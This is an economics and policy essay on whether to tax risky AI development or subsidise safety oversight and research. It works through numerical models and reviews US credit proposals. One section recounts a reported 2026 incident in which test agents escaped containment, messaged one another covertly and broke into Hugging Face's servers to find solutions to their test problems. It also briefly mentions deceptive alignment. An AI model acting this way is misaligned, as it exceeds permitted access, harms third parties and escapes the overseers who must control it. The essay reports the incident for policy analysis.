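# Taxing risky AI development or subsidizing safety: Pigouvian instruments for catastrophic AI risk

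## Why do AI developers underspend on safety, and what could a tax or a subsidy change?

Pigouvian instruments are taxes and subsidies that correct prices that leave out an activity's effects on other people. The idea goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and governments now apply it to fuel, alcohol and carbon emissions. Economists and lawyers have begun to ask whether it also suits advanced AI. The companies that train the most capable AI systems sell access to them and keep most of the proceeds. If one of those systems helped a terrorist group build a biological weapon, most of the damage would fall on people who had no part in the business. A government could charge developers for the risk they create or pay part of the cost of making their systems safer.

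The risk at issue is catastrophic risk, which Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe as high-impact, irreversible damage from AI development. Their examples include loss of control, in which AI systems turn on humanity, and severe misuse, such as designing bioweapons that could wipe out large populations. They discuss higher electricity bills near data centers and job losses from automation separately, because those harms are easier to observe and raise different tax questions.

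### Pigou's remedy

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity's price leaves out and that falls on people who did not choose the activity. Factory smoke is the standard example. A factory owner pays for coal, labor and machines, and customers pay the owner, but neither pays for the harm the smoke does to neighbors. Pigou listed what smoke cost the residents of large towns: damage to buildings and vegetables, washing clothes and cleaning rooms, and extra artificial light. The owner therefore burns more coal than he would if he had to pay these costs.

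Faivre and Cen point out that Pigou did not use the word "externality". He wrote of a gap between the private and the social "net product" of an investment, meaning what it returns to the investor and what it returns to everybody. He argued that the state could close the gap with "bounties and taxes". A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Suppose that each ton of coal does £15 of damage to the neighbors, and that the last ton a factory burns earns its owner £10. Without a tax, he burns it, and the town as a whole loses £5. With a tax of £15 a ton, he leaves it unburned. He still burns a ton that earns him £40, and he should, because the gain exceeds the damage. The tax therefore allows some smoke, but it makes the owner stop at the point where one more ton would do more harm than good.

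Pigou saw the principle already applied in the British petrol duty and motor-car licence, whose proceeds went to the roads that cars wore out. As an example of a subsidy, he cited public grants for agricultural research. Modern readers may be a little surprised that he listed "resources devoted to the prevention of smoke" with lighthouses and scientific research, among the useful things that investors do too little of. A government can either tax smoke or subsidize its prevention.

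### A harm and a missing benefit

An AI developer deciding how much to spend on safety faces much the same choice as the factory owner, except that the damage is uncertain. Let *s* be its safety spending, *p(s)* the probability of a catastrophe, which falls as spending rises, *D* the total damage, and *λ* the share of that damage the developer would bear. A developer that counts only its own costs spends until the last dollar reduces its own expected loss, *λp(s)D*, by one dollar. Society would want it to continue until the last dollar reduces the whole expected loss, *p(s)D*, by one dollar. If safety spending has diminishing returns and *λ* is below one, the developer spends too little.

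Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. It saves the world $1 billion in expectation, so it is worth buying. But a company with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the measure saves the company only $100 million in expectation, and the company declines to buy it. Limited liability, the rule or fact that a company cannot be made to pay more than it has, is enough to produce this result without malice or carelessness. The share *λ* is still above zero, because developers have reputations and shareholders, and a catastrophe would affect their executives too.

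In *The limits of liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) regards the main market failure in AI as a risk externality, in which developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable systems while third parties with no say carry most of the risk. His preferred remedy is liability in court, and he considers a tax a less practical alternative. He also distinguishes this externality from a public-good problem in safety research, which clarifies much of the debate about taxes and subsidies.

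Safety research is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Suppose a developer spends two years finding a training method that makes AI systems less likely to deceive their users. Once it publishes the method, or some of its researchers change jobs, its rivals soon have the method too. The developer has paid the entire cost and received a fraction of the benefit. Because each developer expects this, each does less research than all of them together would want. Pigou had already described the general problem, and he called research the most important case of it. He wrote that improvements to industrial processes often can be neither patented nor kept secret, so the inventor's extra reward soon passes to the public in lower prices.

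The two failures call for different remedies. Charging a developer for the risk of its own systems gives it a reason to use existing safety methods and look for better ones. But the charge does not reward the developer when its discoveries make other companies' systems safer. The developer might even prefer to keep a discovery to itself, if a safer product meant a smaller tax bill than its rivals faced. For this problem, Weil suggests prizes and other public subsidies, and he sees a continuing role for private philanthropy. A research subsidy helps develop more safety methods, but even a developer with a well-funded safety laboratory would still have no reason to hold back a profitable system whose risks fall on strangers.

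Environmental economists reached a similar conclusion about pollution and clean technology. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, argued that the failure to price pollution and the failure to reward innovation interact, and that together they justify a portfolio of policies. The journal version (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins 2005) added that knowledge spillovers can further weaken the incentive to innovate. An article on the environmental news site Grist said that two market failures need two policy instruments, in that case a carbon price and public support for research. It cited studies in which the combination reached its goal at lower cost than either policy alone. The analogy supports using two instruments for AI, but it doesn't help set the rates, because training runs differ from one another far more than tons of carbon dioxide do.

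A large part of safety spending goes on oversight inputs rather than research. These are what a developer uses to check its AI systems: human reviewers, AI systems that review other AI systems, testing, and the computing that these require. Rivals can copy a method for monitoring an AI system, but an hour of a reviewer's time or a processor running a monitoring program serves only one developer's system. The public-good argument therefore supports paying for research into better oversight, but gives little support to paying a developer's everyday bill for reviewers and computing. A government that subsidizes this bill is addressing the risk externality, by rewarding a precaution instead of taxing the danger.

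Oversight also slows developers down. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned and supervised AI system compared with one that is not. (A system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers and users intended.) *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a version taken from the researcher Paul Christiano, the "safety tax", which it defines as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. Despite the name, no government sets or collects the alignment tax. Developers bear it in wages, computing and time, and can avoid it by skipping the alignment and oversight work. A Pigouvian tax would make skipping that work more expensive, while a safety subsidy, public money that lowers a developer's cost of making its systems safer, would reduce the alignment tax itself.

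The amount by which developers underspend on safety is harder to establish than the reasons. In *Racing to Safety* (*SMU Law Review*, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems more powerful as on safety. They attribute the imbalance to the same gap between private rewards and socialized risks. The ratio fits the theory but cannot prove it, because the right amount of safety spending depends on what the next dollar would achieve, not on how much goes to other work.

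### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI system can hurt outsiders before its developer releases it, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls, left messages for one another through a shared internal service, and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test problems. One of these companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reported that about 700 agents took part,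 citing the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Hugging Face paid for the cleanup before it knew who had caused the damage. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement, while its staff worked around the clock. It also advised its users, who had no connection to OpenAI's test, to replace their own access tokens, a small chore for each of them. The company's cleanup and its users' time were clearly external costs of the test.

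Whether these costs stay external depends on what happens afterwards. By late July, Hugging Face was asking for $100 million worth of computing and the full records of what the agents had done, and OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The figure is a negotiating demand and doesn't measure the damage. A nonprofit safety group later sued OpenAI, seeking changes to its development practices and a court order against unauthorized access by its agents. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit".

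The incident was not a catastrophe. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and its published software packages were clean. One company could repair the losses, and another could afford to pay compensation for them. But the case shows that AI development can impose costs on outsiders before any release or sale. A tax only on sales of AI services would have collected nothing on the model that did most of the damage.

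The Hugging Face breach is less clear evidence of underspending. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledged that one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. More reviewers might have helped, but so might a better way of passing on what the existing ones had already seen, which costs much less. OpenAI has since delayed major training runs and put significantly more computing into monitoring its models' written reasoning, without a tax or a subsidy to prompt it. It evidently has a private incentive to be careful, but that incentive grew after an accident that everyone survived, and a developer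 cannot learn this way from irreversible damage.

### Doubts about the size of the risk

Someone who regards runaway AI as science fiction can accept every step of Pigou's argument and still reject a tax or subsidy. If *p(s)* is close to zero, the expected harm may be too small to justify the cost of administering a tax, and safety spending that looks too low may be about right. This doubt is hard to dispel with data. Faivre and Cen, who favor taxing AI for several other reasons, concede that the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe are "inherently speculative". They also argue that the possibility of a catastrophe does harm even if it never happens, through public fear and society's response. This is a weak basis for taxing developers, because the tax would then depend on how frightened people are.

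Other opponents say little about the probability of catastrophe and argue that caution would hurt growth and jobs. The Tax Foundation, an American research group on tax policy, calls it foolish to design policies that slow the adoption of AI, and blames part of Japan's stagnation since 1990 on its slow uptake of software. This argument would count against a tax even if the risk were moderate, but it has less force against a subsidy for safety, which need not slow anyone. The White House takes a related view, that the United States must win a race to develop AI. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that constraint and base their case for tax incentives on it, because an incentive can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

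Weil (2024) responds to the worry about innovation in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that making developers bear their risks discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. If AI also brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, he favors having governments subsidize those benefits directly. Letting companies pass their risks on to the public is also a subsidy, but it is badly targeted because the companies that take the largest risks receive the most.

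Markets can be expected to deliver AI systems that are reliable for their users, but they have much less reason to deliver safety for everyone else. A more optimistic view is that the market will reward safety by itself. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues for rewards such as tax credits in place of penalties, using the example of Volvo, which built one of the best-known car brands in the world on safety while its rivals competed on horsepower. But people who paid extra for a Volvo were buying protection for themselves and their families. A customer who pays extra for an AI system that is less likely to contribute to a catastrophe is mostly buying protection for strangers, and would get almost the same protection if only the strangers paid.

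A skeptic about catastrophe who rejects the tax for lack of a good risk estimate cannot consistently accept a subsidy meant to prevent catastrophe. As Weil observes, any program to reduce AI risk, including a subsidy, rests at least implicitly on an estimate of the risk, since without one nobody could tell whether the precautions are worth their cost. The public-good argument for a subsidy depends somewhat less on such an estimate. Research into checking AI systems also helps to catch everyday failures, such as fabricated answers and security holes, and rivals can copy it whether or not a catastrophe is likely. Someone who puts the chance of disaster near zero could still support a modest research subsidy for those reasons, but would have little reason to support one large enough to cover the industry's oversight costs.

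## Do a tax on risk and a subsidy for safety lead to the same result?

A government that wants less smoke can charge a factory for every ton of coal it burns, or pay it for every ton it leaves unburned. Take again an owner whose last ton earns him £10 and does £15 of damage. A tax of £15 a ton stops him from burning it, and so does an offer of £15 to leave it unburned, because he would give up £15 to earn £10. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, cite the economists Kneese and Bower for the view that the choice between a charge and a payment makes no difference to how society uses its resources. Oates and Baumol agreed that the two create the same incentive for a given factory, but not that they would have the same result for the whole industry.

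### Equal incentives, unequal profits

Suppose the factory burns 100 tons a week without either policy, and either one leads the owner to cut back to 60. The tax costs him £900, while the payment for the 40 unburned tons brings him £600, so he is £1,500 better off with the payment. If he cut back to 50 tons, the tax would cost £750 and the payment would bring in £750, so the difference would still be £1,500. It is always the £15 rate times the 100 tons he started from. Since the difference doesn't depend on how much he burns now, it gives him no reason to burn more or less. In symbols, a tax at rate *t* on emissions *E* costs *tE*. A payment for keeping emissions below a baseline *B* brings in *t(B − E)*, which is equivalent to the same tax plus a fixed grant of *tB*.

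The grant does affect whether he runs a factory at all. Oates and Baumol credit Bramhall and Mills with pointing out this asymmetry, and report a formal result of their own for an industry that firms can freely enter. Payments raise profits, which attracts new firms. The newcomers' output pushes down the price until the last firm to enter only breaks even. Compared with a tax, the industry ends up with more firms, more output and a lower price. Each factory is cleaner than it would be without any policy, but there are more of them. Oates and Baumol thought it plausible that total emissions would be higher than with no policy.

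The result describes the long run in a competitive industry, which the handful of companies that train the most capable AI systems do not closely resemble. Still, a company deciding whether to join them also looks at total profit, so a grant can lead it to enter. But entry would come one large developer at a time, and the price might not fall smoothly in response.

A payment for harm avoided also needs a baseline, and a new AI developer has no record from which to set one. If the government gives newcomers the same baseline as established developers, the payment attracts them into the industry, but if it gives them none, they receive no payment for being careful. An established developer would have a reason to look as dangerous as possible in the year when officials set its baseline.

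Subsidies are also open to the objection that they are unfair. *Taxes versus subsidies* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from a textbook (second edition, 1988), compares polluters who ask for public money to a robber who asks his victims to pay him to stop. The chapter allows for harder cases, such as a factory that opened far from any town and was later surrounded by houses. AI developers can't easily claim to be in that position, since the people at risk were there first.

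### What a subsidy for oversight leaves out

A government that cannot set a baseline can pay part of what a developer spends on oversight. This differs from paying for harm avoided, because harm depends on how much the developer builds as well as on how carefully it works. A tax on expected harm gives the developer a reason to adjust both. In *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001) explain that a firm that pays for each unit of ordinary pollution will look for the cheapest way to reduce it, whether by changing its fuel, fitting a scrubber or disposing of its waste differently. A tax on the firm's output would give it no reason to do any of these things.

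A subsidy for oversight has the opposite gap because it doesn't discourage output. Fullerton and Mohr (2002), in *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax*, separate a "substitution effect" (less damage per unit of output) from an "output effect" (a change in the number of units). A pollution tax reduces both damage per unit and output. A subsidy for cleaner production reduces damage per unit, but it also lowers the firm's costs, so the firm may produce more. Total pollution rises if the increase in output more than offsets the fall in pollution per unit.

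A subsidy raises output more when it relieves a larger cost. Fullerton and Mohr expect little effect in industries where pollution control is a negligible share of total cost. They note that American producers of petroleum and coal products spent about two cents per dollar of output on it, and producers of stone, clay and glass about a tenth of that. If AI laboratories spend as little on safety as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate, cheaper oversight alone would probably not cause a large expansion today. The effect could be larger where oversight is delaying a release, because a subsidy for faster testing would also bring the release forward.

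*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) also finds that fines and subsidies can create the same incentive to invest in safety. In its model, one company supplies an AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The firms lose money when the AI gives bad advice or offensive answers, and they can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training. If a firm invests in safety at all, the amount depends on the cost of accidents divided by the cost of training, so doubling the cost of accidents through fines has the same effect on its total level of safety as halving the cost of training through a subsidy. But fines reduce profits, while subsidies raise them and require public money. Tsoy studies everyday errors rather than catastrophes and holds the number of firms fixed, so the model does not show how this difference in profits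 would affect entry into the market.

### A developer's choice in numbers

A small example shows how much these differences matter. All sums are in billions of dollars. A developer chooses its scale *q*, which is roughly how much it builds and runs, and its oversight spending *s*. Its profit before subtracting oversight spending and harm is 11*q* − *q*²/2, so each additional unit of scale earns less than the one before. Expected harm is 36*q*/(1 + *s*), so doubling the scale doubles it. Oversight reduces expected harm with diminishing returns. The first billion halves it, and the second removes another sixth of the original amount. The developer bears one ninth of the harm, and other people bear the rest.

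With no policy, the developer counts only its own expected loss, 4*q*/(1 + *s*). It buys oversight until the last dollar reduces that loss by one dollar, which happens when 1 + *s* = 2√*q*. It expands until the profit on the last unit of scale, 11 − *q*, equals its own expected loss on that unit, 4/(1 + *s*). Together, these conditions give a scale of 10.4 and oversight spending of 5.4. Expected harm is 58, more than the developer's profit after paying for oversight, so society would be slightly better off without the developer.

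An ex-ante tax, which the government charges in advance, on the other eight ninths of expected harm makes the developer count all of it. In both of the developer's conditions, 36 replaces 4, which gives a scale of 9 and oversight spending of 17. The table compares this outcome with those of the other policies. Net social value is gross profit minus oversight spending and all expected harm. Taxes and subsidies are left out because they only move money between the developer and the public, although raising public money has costs that the example ignores.

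| Policy | Scale | Oversight spending | Expected harm | Net social value | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 10.4 | 5.4 | 58.0 | −3.1 | 48.4 |
| Tax on eight ninths of expected harm | 9.0 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Payment at the same rate for harm avoided | 9.0 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 75.0 |
| Subsidy of eight ninths of oversight spending | 10.8 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 22.0 | 56.2 |
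| Best tax on scale alone | 7.3 | 4.4 | 48.6 | 0.6 | 22.2 |

The payment for harm avoided is measured against the unregulated harm of 58. The developer makes the same choices as under the tax but ends up with 51.5 more. The extra 51.5 is a fixed grant, like the one in the coal example but larger.

The oversight subsidy achieves about 95 percent of the ideal tax's improvement over no policy. The developer counts only one ninth of the benefit of oversight, but with the subsidy it also pays only one ninth of the cost, so it buys the right amount of oversight for any given scale. However, it still chooses too large a scale, because it counts only 0.2 of the roughly 1.8 in expected harm that one more unit of scale adds. Without any policy it would count about 0.6, so better oversight gives it less reason to limit its scale, which grows from 10.4 to 10.8. Total harm still falls substantially, because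 scale increases by only 4 percent while harm per unit of scale falls by two thirds.

In this example, a tax on scale alone achieves almost none of the available gain. The best rate, about 3 per unit of scale, shrinks the developer by almost a third. But the tax doesn't reward oversight, and a smaller developer has less of its own to lose, so oversight spending falls from 5.4 to 4.4 and most of the harm remains. A tax on computing, which a government might choose because computing is easy to count, would be a tax of this kind.

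### The next developer

Suppose a second developer could enter, with the same profits and risks as the first but in a separate market, so that the two don't compete. It would first have to spend 30 on research and data centers. Under the tax, it expects a payoff of 23.5 before this entry cost, so it stays out. That is also best for society, which would spend 30 to gain 23.5. Under the subsidy, the developer expects 56.2, so it enters, and society loses 8.0 as a result. With only one developer, society is 1.5 worse off under the subsidy than under the tax, and the second developer's entry raises that difference to more than 9.

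The newcomer would enter even with no policy, because it would expect a payoff of 48.4, and its entry would then cost society about 33. The subsidy makes its entry much less harmful but doesn't prevent it. In the example, the only developers who enter because of the subsidy are those with fixed costs between 48.4 and 56.2. Much of the difference in entry between the two policies arises because the tax keeps out developers whose profits depend on leaving the harm to others.

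Even so, subsidized entry can undo the gain in safety, as Oates and Baumol feared. A single developer produces expected harm of 58 without a subsidy and 19.7 with one. If two newcomers with fixed costs of 52 then enter, the three together produce 59.1, slightly more than the single unsubsidized developer, even though each of them is far safer.

Governments may also want more developers for reasons the example leaves out, such as lower prices or less concentrated power. Those benefits could justify some of the entry, but not the use of a safety subsidy to attract it, because the subsidy pays a newcomer according to how much it spends on oversight, regardless of how much it adds to competition.

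### When the subsidy stops working

The subsidy did well because the developer already bore some of the harm itself. To get the right amount of oversight, the government must pay a share of its cost equal to the share of the harm that falls on others. That is eight ninths if the developer bears a ninth of the harm, and 99 percent if it bears a hundredth. With a subsidy of only 90 percent, a developer bearing a hundredth of the harm would spend 5.3 on oversight in the example instead of 18.9. A developer bearing a ninth of the harm spends about 5.3 with no subsidy.

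If the developer bore none of the harm, a subsidy below the full cost of oversight would not persuade it to buy any. With a 99 percent subsidy, it would still pay a cent on the dollar for oversight that earned it nothing. At 100 percent it would have no financial reason to prefer one amount over another, and above 100 percent it would profit from every test, even useless ones. The government would then have to decide how much oversight the developer needed, and either buy it or require it.

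Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use a model close to this extreme. Their developer chooses how far to go beyond existing technology. Going further makes its system more useful but the side effects less certain. The developer suffers those side effects only as any household does, so in a large population it bears a tiny share of the harm. They analyze taxes instead of subsidies, and find that an ex-post tax, charged after the harm occurs and equal to it, would work if everyone agreed about the risks and the developer could pay, but fails under limited liability. An ex-ante tax avoids this problem, but they consider it impractical for other reasons, including disagreement about the risks.

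Limited liability weakens a subsidy as well as an ex-post tax. A subsidy multiplies the developer's existing motive for care, and a company that can lose at most $100 billion has little motive to prevent the worst part of a $10 trillion disaster. The right subsidy rate depends only on the developer's share of the harm. If that share were fixed, the government could set the rate without estimating the size of the disaster. But when the developer's loss is capped at its assets, its share is those assets divided by the damage, so the government needs the estimate. The company bears a tenth of $1 trillion in damage, which makes the right subsidy 90 percent. It bears a hundredth of $10 trillion in damage, which makes the right subsidy 99 percent.

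The example also favored the subsidy by assuming that oversight works extremely well, with spending of 5 removing five sixths of the harm. Suppose instead that expected harm is 8*q* + *q*/(1 + *s*), so that oversight can remove at most 1 of every 9 units of harm. An eight-ninths subsidy now raises oversight spending from almost nothing to 2.2, but the developer keeps a scale of about 10 and society loses 25.9, hardly better than the loss of 29.6 with no policy. The best tax on scale alone reduces the scale to 2. The developer then spends nothing on oversight, yet net social value is 2.0, close to the 2.2 that an ideal tax on harm would achieve. The tax now does better than the subsidy because oversight removes so little of the harm that large reductions in harm have to come from a smaller scale.

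Environmental economists have found similar reversals. *A carbon tax or a subsidy?* (Guo and Huang, 2022) compares the two policies when a clean firm competes with a heavy emitter and the government may use only one. The better choice changes from the subsidy to the tax as the damage per unit of the emitter's product rises.

For AI, the choice between a subsidy and a scale tax thus depends on how much additional oversight reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is a technical question that economics cannot settle. The answer may differ from one danger to another. More testers will probably find more security holes, but it is much less clear that more reviewers would recognize deception by a system that understood its work better than they did. A government could reasonably subsidize oversight of today's systems and still want to slow the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to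 check.

### Two instruments

When a government cannot tax the harm itself, it can combine a subsidy for care with a tax on scale. *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2003) describes this combination as a generalized deposit-refund system. A customer who buys a bottled drink pays a deposit and gets it back by returning the bottle. Nobody has to catch people who litter, because they have already paid the deposit.

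Fullerton and Mohr tested the idea on a model of toxic waste in which some firms dump illegally. Officials can't tax illegal dumping because it leaves no invoice, but they can subsidize legal disposal and tax what the firms sell. A 35 percent subsidy alone reduced illegal dumping from 2,241 barrels to 1,307. It also made waste cheaper to produce, so total waste rose from 10,841 barrels to 15,685, and even legal waste does some damage. The net gain to society was $155,000. Adding the best output tax to the same subsidy raised the gain to $347,000. When Fullerton and Mohr chose both rates together, a 64 percent subsidy and a 180 percent output tax ended illegal dumping entirely and raised the gain to $514,000. An ideal tax on dumping would have had exactly the same result if officials could have collected it.

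The combination also works in the AI example, up to a point. Subsidizing eight-ninths of oversight spending and taxing each unit of scale at about 1.8 leads the developer to the ideal scale of 9 and oversight spending of 17. The tax raises 16.0 and the subsidy costs 15.1, so the tax covers the subsidy. Tsoy similarly suggests that taxes on AI companies could help finance a safety subsidy for the supplier of their model.

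But the developer's payoff is now 38.6, compared with 23.5 under the ideal tax, so the newcomer with fixed costs of 30 enters. Fullerton and Mohr's waste model avoided this problem because it had a fixed number of firms. Here the government would also need something like an annual license fee of 15.1 per developer to recover the subsidy money without changing anyone's incentive to spend it well. *Equivalence of Taxes and Subsidies in the Control of Production Externalities* similarly concludes that, for firms with older and newer equipment, the right mix of unit subsidies and lump sums can match a tax's results on two goals, such as total output and total damage, under reasonable conditions. A subsidy can therefore lead to the same result as a tax, but only if the government combines it with other payments or charges and sets each rate correctly.

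Two of Fullerton and Mohr's caveats apply fairly strongly to AI. First, if production has several clean inputs, the government must subsidize all of them. A subsidy for monitoring software alone would encourage developers to replace human reviewers with software, even where the reviewers were better at the job. Second, if firms differ, the right rates vary from firm to firm. Fullerton and Mohr still expected a uniform pair of instruments to do better than a uniform subsidy alone.

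No combination of taxes and subsidies can guarantee a particular level of safety, because nobody knows exactly how developers will respond to a price. Oates and Baumol raised this problem for pollution that becomes much more damaging beyond some threshold. They favored a tax to reduce emissions in normal times and a legal ceiling to keep emissions away from the threshold. The risk of an irreversible catastrophe is an obvious candidate for such a ceiling. The tax and the subsidy would then encourage developers to stay well below it, and would not have to prevent disaster on their own.

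All of these combinations deal with a single market failure, the harm that a developer's systems may do to others. Even a perfect tax on that harm would not solve the public-good problem in safety research, which is a separate market failure. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave the general rule that a government needs at least as many instruments as it has targets. Except by luck, a single rate cannot be right for both the risk a developer creates and the knowledge it gives away.

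Suppose three developers each pay the ideal tax, and one of them could invent a better way to detect deception by AI systems. The research would cost $3 billion. Each developer could then adopt the method for $500 million and reduce its expected harm by $2 billion. After adoption costs, the three would gain $4.5 billion in total, so the research is worth doing. But the inventor would gain only $1.5 billion, and its rivals would get the rest without paying for the research. The inventor would therefore not do the research unless someone else contributed at least $1.5 billion. A public research grant could provide that money.

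Without the tax, the grant achieves much less. A developer that bears a ninth of the harm would save about $220 million by adopting the method, but adoption costs $500 million. The government could therefore fund all the research and still see no developer use the published method. If it also covered a little over half the cost of adoption, all three developers would use the method, but they would still ignore eight ninths of the remaining harm when deciding how much to build.

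## What taxes and subsidies have been proposed or enacted?

Members of the US Congress proposed many taxes on AI in 2026, mostly to raise money for displaced workers, communities near data centers or the public. The most detailed plans to pay developers for safety came from an advocacy group and two law professors. Neither plan has become law, and none of the taxes closely resembles a charge on expected harm.

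### A credit for safety research

The simpler of the two subsidy plans is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from March 2025. It proposes a tax credit that would let a developer subtract 25 percent of its spending on research into AI security and responsible development from the tax it owes. To qualify, the developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings with redactions where security required them, and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a document explaining how it assesses the risks of its systems and what safeguards it applies. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme. The credit would expire after ten years, partly to make Congress review whether it had worked.

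Eight kinds of research would qualify for the credit: governance, security against attacks, robustness and fail-safe mechanisms, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between humans and AI. Only some of these have much to do with catastrophic risk. A dollar spent on privacy would earn as much credit as a dollar spent on detecting deception by an AI system, so a developer could claim the full amount without doing any research on catastrophic risk.

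The publication rule helps with the public-good problem in safety research, because rivals could use the research the credit funds. The credit would do less about the harm a developer's own systems may cause, because its rate is low and it targets research rather than routine spending on reviewers and computing. Suppose the credit applied to all oversight spending by the developer in the earlier example, which bears a ninth of the expected harm. That spending would rise from $5.4 billion to $6.5 billion, and expected harm would fall from $58 billion to about $50 billion. A subsidy of eight ninths reduced the expected harm to $19.7 billion.

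### What the credit is worth

In the group's own worked example, the credit is worth much less than 25 percent of qualifying spending. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, imagines a company called Matrix with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying spending. He treats a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as the "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the exemption reduces Matrix's tax bill from $210 million to $207.9 million, a saving of $2.1 million. A true credit would save the company the full $10 million.

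The exemption is therefore worth about 5 cents per dollar of research, rather than the credit's 25. Haykel presents the exemption as one way of applying the credit, but he may have conflated the two. A bill would have to specify which one applies.

The rule that spending must exceed the previous year's also weakens the incentive. Haykel says it is meant to reward new research instead of paying for existing work. But it is unclear from the proposal whether the credit applies to all of a developer's qualifying spending or only to the increase.

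In the Matrix example, the credit applies to all of a developer's safety spending in any year when that spending rises. Suppose one developer spent $40 million last year and plans to spend $41 million, $42 million and $43 million over the next three years. It qualifies every year and collects $31.5 million in total. A second developer also starts from $40 million but spends $60 million in the first year, when it has a dangerous new system to test, and $50 million in each of the next two. It collects $15 million for the first year and nothing afterwards, because its spending never again exceeds the previous year's. The second developer spends $34 million more on safety over the three years but receives less than half as much credit. The rule therefore discourages developers from temporarily increasing safety research by a large amount, even when a dangerous new system requires it.

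If the credit applied only to the increase in research spending, it would cost the government less but barely reward the developer. An extra dollar of research would earn 25 cents this year but raise next year's baseline by a dollar, so a developer whose spending keeps growing would lose 25 cents of next year's credit. It would gain only the use of 25 cents for a year, which is worth about 2.3 cents at a 10 percent return. Under Haykel's exemption, the gain would be worth half a cent.

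A baseline fixed in one early year would avoid this, because spending more now would no longer reduce later credits. But newcomers would still need a baseline, which would be hard to set, and in an industry growing this quickly the fixed figure would soon be too low to separate new research from old.

### Developers that owe no tax

A credit against income tax gives no immediate help to a company that owes none. Matrix has $1 billion in income, but a young AI developer can spend billions on computing and research before it makes a profit. If that developer had to wait five years to use a $10 million credit, the credit would be worth only about $6.2 million today, again at a 10 percent discount rate.

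In a footnote, Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable. If it were refundable, the Treasury would send the loss-making developer $10 million in cash. If it were transferable, the developer could sell it to a profitable company for perhaps $9 million, and the buyer would gain the remaining $1 million. Refunds would deliver more of the money to safety research, although a politician may find it harder to defend a check to an AI company than a smaller tax bill.

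Without one of these provisions, the credit would favor developers owned by large, profitable companies. Two laboratories could do the same research, yet only the one whose parent company owed tax would receive any help that year. The subsidy might then strengthen established technology companies without making their AI systems any safer than those of smaller rivals.

### Rewards for customers

In a 2026 article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader package that combines a credit for AI safety research with tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programs.

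Their model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave pharmaceutical companies tax credits for developing treatments for rare diseases. Writing in AI Frontiers, Arbel argues that the drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He sees the same problem at OpenAI, which publicly promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing it had secured but, by his account, gave it 1 or 2 percent. A credit would help the head of a safety team argue for the next group of engineers or processors. (Whether companies respond to such credits with new research or with new labels for old research is a separate question.)

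The incentive for customers would work like a tax credit for an energy-efficient refrigerator. A business might receive a credit for 10 percent of what it spent on an AI service with a safety certificate, so one that spent $1 million a year would pay $100,000 less in tax. Unlike people who buy a Volvo to protect themselves, these customers would mostly be protecting strangers, but the credit might still persuade them to choose a safer system. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would also have a reason to seek certification, even though American safety rules might not apply to their laboratories.

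The certificate would have to cover properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Arbel concedes that nobody yet has a complete set of criteria and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and revising them every six or twelve months. Until the tests improved, the government might be rewarding systems that were good at passing them, whether or not they were safe.

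A customer credit also makes AI cheaper to use. If every large developer obtained a certificate, the credit would no longer favor one over another and would simply subsidize AI services. Developers would then build and run more systems. Fullerton and Mohr found the same problem with subsidies for clean production. A tax on uncertified systems would create the same price difference without encouraging the industry to expand.

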